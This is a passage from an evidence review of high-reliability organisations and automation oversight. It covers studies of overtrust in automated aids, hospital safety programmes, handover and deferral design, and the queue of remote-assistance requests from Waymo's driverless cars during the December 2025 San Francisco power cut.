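Roberts concedes that most HRO research still begins by choosing organisations that researchers believe are, or should be, highly reliable. This is the field's main methodological weakness. If staff check each other's work at every carrier and power plant in a study, the study can't show whether organisations without such checks have more accidents. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, defends the original choice as deliberate, since the Berkeley group never intended to test a large sample. This is a fair defence of the early fieldwork, but it doesn't make that fieldwork proof that the practices prevent accidents.

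The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of the US nuclear arsenal. The organisation in charge of nuclear weapons had as much motive and money as any to be highly reliable, yet Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in its records. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm rang at other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm. Pilots there went to their nuclear-armed interceptors but were stopped before they took off.

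Sagan drew on the episode to argue that extra safeguards can cause accidents as well as prevent them, because each one adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Safeguards can also hide faults, and people may take more risks when they believe a backup will save them. An optimist could answer that no weapon went off by accident and that people caught these errors in time. The record supports both readings because it contains both failed safeguards and successful recoveries. Perhaps for this reason, La Porte replied that his group's work continued Perrow's and had never been its rival.

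Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and several colleagues raised a different objection in 2009, that reliability is not the same as safety. A part can do exactly what its specification requires and still contribute to an accident, as the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX later did. They also argued that the famous HROs had easier problems than their reputation suggests. Their technology was well understood, and the rules of air traffic control keep aircraft far enough apart that one error rarely causes a collision. Schulman largely accepts the point about technology. He writes that HROs know their systems well from physical principles and long experience, which gives their staff an agreed idea of what counts as an error. An organisation that has just installed a machine-learning system lacks both that knowledge and that agreement.

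The sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in 2007 that researchers had never agreed on what an HRO is. Roberts had once suggested asking how often an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't. By that standard almost any airline or chemical plant would qualify, including some with poor safety records. Rochlin's criteria are stricter, but Roberts acknowledges that the chapters of her own book still don't share a definition. Bourrier adds that the founders used the term only for organisations to which society allows no failure at all, and that they never regarded NASA as one.

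The narrower definition makes it clearer how unusual the sites' resources were. According to Schulman, public dread of a nuclear release or a mid-air collision gives these organisations steady money, political support and strict regulation. A company whose failures only cost money has to justify each spare crew and each unnecessary shutdown while competing with companies that do without them. The practices may therefore work only where someone is willing to fund them for decades.

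Some studies compare plants that use similar technology but are organised differently. Bourrier studied maintenance at four and later five nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon. Workers at some plants often departed informally from the written rules to get their jobs done, while workers at others rarely needed to. She traced the difference to how each plant organised the work. Her findings support the idea that organisation shapes behaviour at a plant, but they don't connect that behaviour with accident rates, which are too low at any one plant to compare.

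An organisation can also lose good habits faster than it builds them. In February 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship near Hawaii, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, notes that the sonar operator and a technician failed to question their captain's actions, although their jobs required it. It judges that the submarine stopped being an HRO within hours. The example supports the idea that speaking up matters, but it also shows how easily people can protect the theory from a failure by deciding afterwards that the organisation was no longer an HRO.

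### Results from hospitals

Hospitals can provide better evidence because there are many of them and they record harm often enough to count it. Many adopted HRO methods after a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine drew attention to deaths from preventable errors. Bourrier doubts that a hospital can ever be an HRO, because its departments are less unified than those of a nuclear plant or an airline. A hospital could still benefit from the methods without being an HRO.

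Cincinnati Children's Hospital reported one of the most impressive improvements. It trained staff to prevent errors, analysed the causes of serious events, shared the lessons and made its leaders more directly responsible for safety. In 2012 Stephen Muething and colleagues reported that serious safety events had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days. But the study compared a single hospital with its own past, without a control group, and the hospital's own staff decided which events counted as serious. The changes also happened together, so nobody could tell which of them had worked.

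In Michigan intensive care units, Peter Pronovost and colleagues had staff follow a short checklist when inserting a catheter into a large vein, and reported infection rates back to each unit. They also allowed nurses to stop a doctor who skipped a step, much as the junior sailor can stop flights. The median rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months and stayed at zero for the rest of the 18-month study. Pronovost presented the work as a model of high reliability in health care.

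When England copied the programme, hospitals joined in stages, so researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting. In adult units the infection rate fell by about 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But it fell at a similar pace in the hospitals that hadn't yet joined. Julian Bion and colleagues concluded in 2013 that much of the improvement was part of a wider trend. Without the waiting hospitals for comparison, England's results would have looked like Michigan's. The waiting hospitals may have started early because they knew the programme was coming, in which case the comparison would understate its effect.

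Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe tried to measure the habits themselves. In 2007 they surveyed about 1,700 nurses in 125 hospital units on behaviour such as discussing mistakes and using one another's expertise. Units with higher scores later reported fewer medication errors and patient falls. The result is encouraging because the survey came before the errors. However, it depends on reported errors, and Edmondson had found that nurses in better-led units report more of them. If that also happened here, the study would have understated the benefit. Better staffing might also have led to both higher scores and fewer errors.

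In a 2019 evidence review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Stephanie Veazie and colleagues also found that hospitals which ran broad HRO programmes for at least two years tended to see better safety culture and fewer serious events. They rated the strength of this evidence as low, mainly because the studies lacked control groups and the hospitals had made other changes at the same time. None of these programmes tested whether staff became better at noticing or handling the failure of an automated system.

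## Which measures against overtrust have worked in tests?

Experimenters have tested measures narrower than the hospital programmes, mostly on students who supervised a simulated aircraft or life-support system for an hour or two. Several of these measures led people to check more or miss fewer faults. But a measure that helps people notice faults the system misses may not help them when the system gives a wrong answer.

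### Practice with an aid that fails

Warning people that an aid can fail does little to prevent overtrust, as Skitka's tests with students showed. Seeing the aid fail might do more, because people who have had to catch a fault themselves have evidence that checking is worthwhile.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on engineering students, using the simulated life-support system described earlier, whose aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All 23 students in the analysis had spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand, and the researchers warned all of them that the aid might fail. During practice with the aid, one group saw it detect all ten faults. The other group saw it miss two of the ten, and an experimenter told them after each twenty-minute unit how well they had spotted faults.

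The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and practised with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
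| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice with misses made a large difference the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second miss, the groups performed almost equally well, presumably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first. At a parcel hub, that first miss could affect several hundred parcels, so it is better for staff to learn the lesson in training.

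The practice did nothing to protect students from the wrong diagnosis, and the aid had never given them one in training. Both groups opened only about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting its diagnosis. In an earlier experiment with 24 people, which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, some participants practised with an aid that gave false diagnoses. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not check the system any more than the others while the aid was reporting no fault. As mentioned earlier, 21% of all participants in this experiment still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

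People evidently judge each function of an aid separately. A supervisor who has practised with absurd trailer plans may read every plan closely and still assume that nothing is wrong when the alarm panel is quiet. Her training therefore has to include each kind of failure the hub is worried about, which is difficult when nobody yet knows how a new system will fail.

The percentages for missed faults come from only about ten people in each group. Manzey and colleagues ran a larger test with 88 students, half of whom received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20.4%). Among the students who saw the early failure and worked for the full two hours, trust recovered after about twenty correct diagnoses, but checking stayed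 high throughout. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students without the early failure. A single bad experience affected checking for longer than it affected trust, which is encouraging, but the experiment lasted only two hours.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion well for warnings and classroom teaching, but practice with automation failures clearly reduced some errors.

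A recent trial with a language model suggests that training alone is not enough to prevent overtrust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed twenty hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73%, while doctors with error-free advice scored about 85%. The training did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

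### Planting known faults

After training, people return to automation that mostly works, so faults become rare again, and rarity itself makes people miss things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Airports try to counter this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If she passes it, the software shows her what she missed. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they otherwise would, and they get feedback that they almost never get from ordinary bags.

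The best evidence that frequent targets and feedback help comes from a related method. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported a study of 125 newly trained American screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags held a threat and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags held a threat and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. In the fifth, threats were rare again, and the screeners found more of them than in the first three blocks. Some of the gain may have come from practice. The screeners had also become more willing to call a bag suspicious, which usually means more false alarms. And the study tested one concentrated burst of threats, whereas projection spreads them thinly over a working day.

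Nobody in these studies was supervising automation, but a supervisor of reliable software faces a similar problem because its errors are rare. If a hub's planning software produces one dangerous trailer plan in 2,000 and the supervisor reviews 40 plans a night, she will see a dangerous plan about once in fifty nights. If the hub replaces one good plan with a bad one every night, she will see bad plans about fifty times as often. The experiments on practice suggest that she would get better at catching plans of that kind, but not necessarily at noticing a fault that never appears in a plan.

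Planting faults also lets the hub roughly measure how well people check. It can't do this with real faults, because it doesn't know how many went unnoticed. If a supervisor catches 16 of 20 planted faults in a month, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. Twenty faults are enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank her against a colleague who caught 18.

A planted fault could also cause harm if the sorter acted on it, so the hub would have to withdraw the bad plan automatically before that happened, much as F-Secure's "soft" rules record a decision without carrying it out. The supervisor should not find out that a fault was planted until she has responded to it. Otherwise she may learn to recognise planted faults, or dismiss a real fault as another test.

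### Taking the task back for a while

Letting people do the job by hand for a few minutes is a less deceptive way to keep them attentive. Someone who has just read the gauges herself knows which values are normal and where to look for trouble.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether briefly taking over an automated task helps people detect the automation's failures afterward. In three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel while supervising an automated engine monitor. All groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first forty minutes. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had missed a set standard did so, and in the control groups the automation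 ran throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups with manual periods detected significantly more of its failures.

Ten minutes in ninety would be a short time to spend on a lasting improvement, but a later attempt to build on the result was less successful. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested five-minute manual spells with 54 undergraduates over four 25-minute sessions. The students detected more malfunctions and reacted faster while they had control, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Five minutes may have been too short, or the experiment, with only nine students in each combination of conditions, may have been too small to detect a lasting benefit.

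Eye-tracking gives the method some support. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues compared automation that ran without interruption for 90 minutes with automation that people took over at planned times. Without interruption, people looked less and less at automation that never failed, and more and more at automation that never worked. Planned take-overs made both changes much smaller. They may therefore have helped people keep watching good automation, but they also weakened a sensible response to bad automation. Looking more doesn't guarantee detecting more failures either, since some people have looked at a reading without taking it in.

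*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine during the work. It improved situation awareness and the handling of failures by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55), which would put the average person with adaptive automation ahead of about 62% of people without it. However, some of the systems took work away from busy operators rather than giving it back, and some of the comparisons were with fully manual work, so the average is only indirect evidence that spells of manual work help.

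Johnson also found that the benefits were smallest and least consistent when the operator's own poor performance triggered the switch. Operators could see such a switch as a correction and become more anxious. But in the 1996 experiment, people who took over because of a poor score also improved. Even so, a hub can explain a fixed schedule more easily than a rule that hands planning back to supervisors after they perform badly.

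Periods of manual work may preserve skill as well as attention, but there is very little evidence on this. None of the 35 studies followed people's skills over the long term. Two tested how well participants did the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

### Flying by hand

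Aviation regulators have recommended manual practice mainly to keep pilots capable of taking over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload is low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued similar guidance that year. This guidance is much weaker than requiring a set number of hours. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

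Practice seems to matter for manual flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots from long-haul fleets, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The researchers could not assign pilots to fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, thousands of extra flying hours apparently did not make up for a lack of recent practice, which suggests that experience alone is not enough.

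When automation fails, pilots need to navigate and diagnose problems as well as handle the aircraft precisely. The pilots tested by Casner and colleagues struggled more with navigation and diagnosis than with handling, and steering by hand while the computer navigates gives little practice at either of those skills. Similarly, a supervisor who approves loads manually gets little practice at planning if the software still tells her which trailer to fill next. To practise planning, she would need to work out the whole plan, including what is due to arrive.

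Manual practice during real operations also immediately raises workload and loses some of the automation's precision, which is why the FAA suggested doing it in quiet periods. Simulators are a better place to practice handling unusual instrument failures, because a mistaken response there harms nobody.

### Making people accountable

The measures described so far change what people experience at work. Another approach is to tell people they will have to answer for their decisions, in the hope that they will look for evidence they could use to defend themselves.

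Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with students who used an imperfect aid in a simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors, of both omission and commission, than those who were not accountable. Practice with one kind of failure had a narrower benefit. Holding people accountable also costs little, because it needs no simulator or planted faults.

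Among professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, however, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Perhaps professional pilots take responsibility for granted, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a manager couldn't produce the same behaviour by announcing a new policy.

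What people have to account for also matters. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people don't know in advance which answer their audience prefers and expect to explain how they reached a decision rather than only how it turned out. A supervisor who has to explain late trailers but never unchecked plans has good reason to accept whatever the software proposes. If a plan goes wrong, following the software is also easier to defend than overriding it.

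Extra work can further weaken the incentive to reject bad suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. When reviewers had to correct the errors they flagged, they became less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A hub that makes its supervisor rewrite every plan she rejects could easily discourage her from rejecting plans, even if it holds her accountable for bad ones.

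### Asking for a judgement first

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Asking for their judgement first lets them compare it with the machine's and look again where the two differ.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 online participants, who chose ingredients to swap to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI recommended swaps and was sometimes wrong. Some participants simply saw its recommendation with an explanation. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think: they decided before seeing the recommendation, waited for it to appear, or had to request it.

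Participants with these designs relied less on wrong recommendations than those who saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. They gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who generally enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, so the designs may help least where people are least attentive. The main result combines all three designs, so it doesn't show how much deciding first contributed.

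*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) is a more direct test with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool, and some recorded provisional findings before seeing the tool's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed themselves. Surprisingly, recording provisional findings did not make the task take longer, which counts in the method's favour.

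With language models, whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first has made little difference to average accuracy. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians a custom GPT system that compared its diagnosis with theirs. Clinicians scored 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those using conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, so deferring to it was usually right. An average from such a study therefore doesn't show whether judging first helps doctors catch the AI's remaining errors.

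A study by Shi and colleagues shows why an independent judgement might still be worth collecting. The unaided raters, Sonnet or both had the right answer on 78.0% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The difference is made up of Sonnet's mistakes that people could have corrected, and the raters corrected fewer of them when they had Sonnet's help.

When the raters and the model disagree, it is hard to know which answer to use. The unaided raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and the raters wrong on 15.5%, so always siding with the raters would have been less accurate than always siding with Sonnet. Shi and colleagues also tried rules that chose between the answers based on the model's and the raters' confidence. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below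 the better single source. The raters had no chance to revise their answers after seeing the model's, so the study did not test whether judging first helps. It does show that collecting two independent opinions is only useful with a good way to settle disagreements.

A parcel hub often has a weighbridge, so a supervisor can weigh a trailer when her estimate differs from the software's. Drawing up every plan herself before seeing the software's would take up much of the time the software saves. The hub could instead ask for her estimate on a random sample of trailers and on any that are close to the legal weight limit.

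The studies of these measures used different tasks and counted different errors, so the effects below can't be ranked against one another.

| Measure | Effect | Main cost | Tested on professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with real failures | Large reduction in errors of the kind practised, with no reliable benefit for other kinds | Training time, and examples of each kind of failure | No; the main experiments used engineering students |
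| Teaching about AI's limits | Did not stop doctors from following wrong advice | Twenty hours of teaching in one trial | Yes, but without an untrained comparison group |
| Planted faults | Screeners found more rare threats after a burst of frequent ones with feedback | False alarms, and the risk that a planted fault escapes | Yes, newly trained screeners, but not people supervising automation |
| Manual spells | Better detection afterwards in one experiment, no lasting gain in another | Lost automation during each spell | Little direct evidence |
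| Flying by hand | Recent practice went with more precise flying | Higher workload during practice | Yes, but only by comparing existing groups of pilots |
| Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors of both kinds among students | Little money, but it may encourage defensive decisions | Yes; imposing it made no clear difference to pilots |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Less reliance on wrong advice, and sometimes on right advice too | Effort, and user dislike | Yes, radiologists and other clinicians, with mixed results |

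## How should an automated system hand work back to people?

Training and planted faults change how people behave around automation, but designers can also change what the automation does when it runs into difficulty. Even a supervisor who has practised planning by hand will start badly if the software stops mid-shift and leaves her forty half-planned trailers with no explanation. The handover, when the system transfers a task to a person, has to come early enough and with enough information for her to succeed.

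### What people need from an automated partner

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with how people coordinate. People who work together make a mostly unspoken agreement, which the paper calls a Basic Compact, to pursue a shared goal and keep each other informed. Anyone who can no longer do their part is expected to tell the others. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on her hazard lights to warn other drivers that she has stopped following the usual rules.

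An automated system that works with people should meet similar requirements. People must be able to predict what it will do, and making it more adaptable can make this harder. Planning software that learns from every night's loads may produce better plans, but a supervisor who can't anticipate them will struggle to tell a clever plan from a faulty one.

People must also be able to direct the system while it runs. Klein and colleagues recommend policies, which are rules that limit what the software may do and that people can change without rewriting the code. On the night of the flood, such a rule would let a supervisor forbid loads for the closed hub and leave the rest of the planning alone. Without one, she could only correct each plan by hand or switch the software off.

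Finally, the system has to show its state and intentions. Klein and colleagues cited pilots whose flight management computers left them wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. All these signals take time and attention, so a designer can't simply add more of them. The researchers also doubted that any existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They argued for what good coordination requires but did not test whether systems that meet those requirements fail less badly.

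### Automation that compensates silently

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that poor feedback causes much of the harm people blame on too much automation. In 1985, for example, one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

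Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would have been just as free from flying, but the first officer would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

A case from 1987 shows how useful such a remark can be. A flight engineer noticed that one fuel tank was draining, although he was feeding all the engines from another. He couldn't explain it, but he told the captain, who then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. The aircraft was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot had been correcting the imbalance without the crew noticing.

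The whole crew could have seen the wheel move before anyone spoke. In an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer overlooked the wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. Feedback therefore has to attract attention as well as be visible.

Norman is wary of alarms, the usual solution, and so are Klein and colleagues. An alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound either so early that people learn to ignore it or too late for them to prepare. Showing the trend might work better. In a parcel hub, the planning software could show how many trailers it has had to rearrange in each hour of the shift. A steady rise would prompt the supervisor to investigate while the software was still keeping up.

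Norman suggests that designers often leave such feedback out because the automation doesn't need it, and their job seems complete once the device works. He also admits that feedback is hard to design for the general case. A programmer could easily write a warning for a leaking tank, but nobody knew how to write one for unfamiliar problems.

His evidence is a few incidents and a thought experiment, but one incident helps to separate the effects of silence from those of automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. Automation played no part in the crash. The captain seldom answered the first officer's calls, so his silence did not alert the first officer.

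Norman's argument fits best when automation hides a growing problem. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed wrong advice. Better feedback also can't replace the practice a pilot loses when a computer navigates for her.

### Does it help to show how the automation works?

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw argues that an aircraft's displays should show the crew the automation's current state, targets and limits, and whether it is approaching a boundary. They should also show whether the data are valid, whether the automation's behaviour is reasonable for the situation, and how to intervene. A hub supervisor could use similar information. If the planning screen showed when staff had last checked the belt scale, she might first suspect that the weights were wrong, rather than the plan.

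Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested such openness in three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full plant simulator. Two experiments used displays that showed how automation was working in individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks, which block an action until conditions are safe. These displays appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the other experiment, automation carried out operating procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity, but the benefits did not reappear.

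Perhaps an operator can understand one controller at a glance, but with a procedure system she has to follow a sequence of steps and the reasons for them. However, the experiment with procedures also used a different kind of display, so we can't tell whether the display or the type of automation made the difference. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that openness helps with automation that takes over whole tasks. Planning software in a hub is more like that kind of automation than like a valve controller.

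Engineers also use the word "transparency" in two opposite senses, which adds to the difficulty. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish seeing into automation (observing how it works) from seeing through it (using it without noticing it). They cite emails between developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software, deliberately chose the second kind. Pilots could ignore the software while it worked, but when it went wrong they had little idea what was moving the plane's nose.

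Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed tests of a leading framework from US military research for showing people what automated agents are doing. Showing more information sometimes improved task performance and trust, but not consistently, and the results for workload and situation awareness were mostly weak. Designers had also applied the framework in different ways, so the tests did not all examine the same thing.

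Explanations take time to read, too. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) consider a hypothetical AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A controller who takes too long to understand a recommendation gains nothing from it. If this happens repeatedly, she may start to ignore the system, or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

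### Giving up functions in a planned order

Some handovers are hard because the automation performs all its functions until it suddenly stops. A system designed for graceful degradation instead drops functions in a planned order as conditions worsen, keeping the most important ones longest.

Suppose the hub's planning software loses its forecast of incoming parcels. It could switch to last week's volumes and mark its plans as provisional. If the real volumes differed too much from last week's, the software could stop assigning trailers but keep adding up the weight in each one. The supervisor would then take over the planning with some warning, and the most tedious calculation would still be automated.

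This works only if the system can detect that conditions have worsened. Larwood and colleagues suggest notifying the operator when a system reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or building in a safety margin, but acknowledge that those limits may be hard to detect. On the night of the flood, every status light in the other hub was green. A planned order also helps little if people can't tell which functions remain. On Air France 447, the flight controls switched to a less protected mode as designed, but the crew still failed to recognise the stall.

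When automation fails in flight, the crew first has to keep the aircraft flying safely, often by disconnecting the automation and doing its work by hand. Knowing which component failed matters little at that moment, so the crew can look for the cause once the aircraft is stable, or leave the system off until mechanics examine it.

A handover screen should begin with what has stopped, what still works and how to reach a safe state. A detailed diagnosis can wait if the system saves the records, but the screen should report bad data immediately. For example, if the belt scale has drifted, a supervisor who takes over the planning needs to know that she can't use the weights, or she will overload the trailers just as the software did.

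A safe state can also be hard to find. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a hub can stop its belt. Even when a machine can stop, stopping may create a problem for everyone around it.

### Deferral and the queue it creates

In deferral, a system passes only the cases it is unsure about to a person and carries on with the rest, instead of handing over the whole task. People then spend their time on difficult cases rather than watching thousands of easy ones, which avoids much of the monitoring that people do badly. Deferral doesn't help when the system is confidently wrong, as with the swapped postcodes, and it works only if someone is free to answer.

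Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and defers 1% of them, or 100 an hour, to staff who can handle 150. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of deferral, the hourly total would usually be between about 80 and 120, and a capacity of 150 would seem more than enough.

But a single disturbance can make many decisions difficult at once. If deferrals rise to 5%, 500 cases arrive every hour and the queue grows by 350 an hour. After two hours, 700 cases are waiting. When conditions return to normal, 100 new cases still arrive every hour, so staff can clear only 50 an hour from the backlog and need 14 hours to finish it.

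In general, if *D* cases an hour arrive during a disturbance that lasts *t* hours, *d* arrive normally, and staff can handle *c*, the time needed to clear the backlog is:

*t* × (*D* − *c*) / (*c* − *d*)

The spare capacity, *c* − *d*, is the slack in the system, and a small amount makes a large difference to recovery.

| Cases staff can handle per hour | Waiting after two hours | Hours to clear afterwards |
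|---|---|---|
| 150 | 700 | 14 |
| 200 | 600 | 6 |
| 300 | 400 | 2 |

A manager who looks only at an average day would see staff with a capacity of 300 working a third of the time. She might cut that capacity to 150, which would be enough until the next disturbance.

Long queues also make answers less useful. If staff take cases in order, a case that arrives at the end of the second hour waits four hours and forty minutes, and its trailer may have left by then. Staff under that pressure may also start approving cases without checking them.

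Besides hiring more people, the hub could take in less work, though at a 5% deferral rate it would have to cut its decisions to 3,000 an hour to stop the queue growing. Staff could deal with urgent cases first. They could also look for a common cause, because one instruction about a closed hub might settle hundreds of cases that the software had deferred separately.

### The San Francisco power cut

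On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where the driverless taxi company Waymo had hundreds of cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company says that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

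Waymo's cars coped well with the power outage at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a newspaper investigation republished by Mass Transit, reports that Waymo said at 4 p.m. that its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

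Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, each lasting two minutes or more according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once, although KQED describes the stoppages as more than 1,500 cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

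#### Does it fit the pattern?

The evening broadly resembles the queue calculation. Waymo says that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. Then a single event caused many cars to send more requests at once, and the people answering them fell behind. According to SFCTA, the company also blamed the surge for the delays on its hotline.

The published figures don't confirm that this is the whole explanation. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, and KQED puts the fleet they serve at about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 had been working and each request had taken a minute, they could have answered 4,200 requests an hour. The 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stoppages come to fewer than 800 an hour if they were spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m. For a backlog to form, the requests must have come in short bursts, taken several minutes each, or reached far fewer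 than 70 people, or many cars must have sent several requests at the same junction. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how quickly staff answered them, and at the hearing it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation.

A car waiting in a queue also causes more trouble than a file does, because it takes up road space. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, pointed out on the website of Stanford CIS, a law and technology research centre, that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Stopping may have been safest for each car, but a few hundred stopped cars helped to jam the streets. Many had their hazard lights on, like the hurried driver that Klein and colleagues describe. The lights warned other drivers that something was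 wrong, but gave firefighters no way to move the cars.

#### Reducing the requests

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that tells its cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This handles many similar questions at once, which should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks in the conditions that originally made the company's engineers cautious. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop could misjudge such a junction. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show that the checks were unnecessary, because remote workers may have confirmed many of them.

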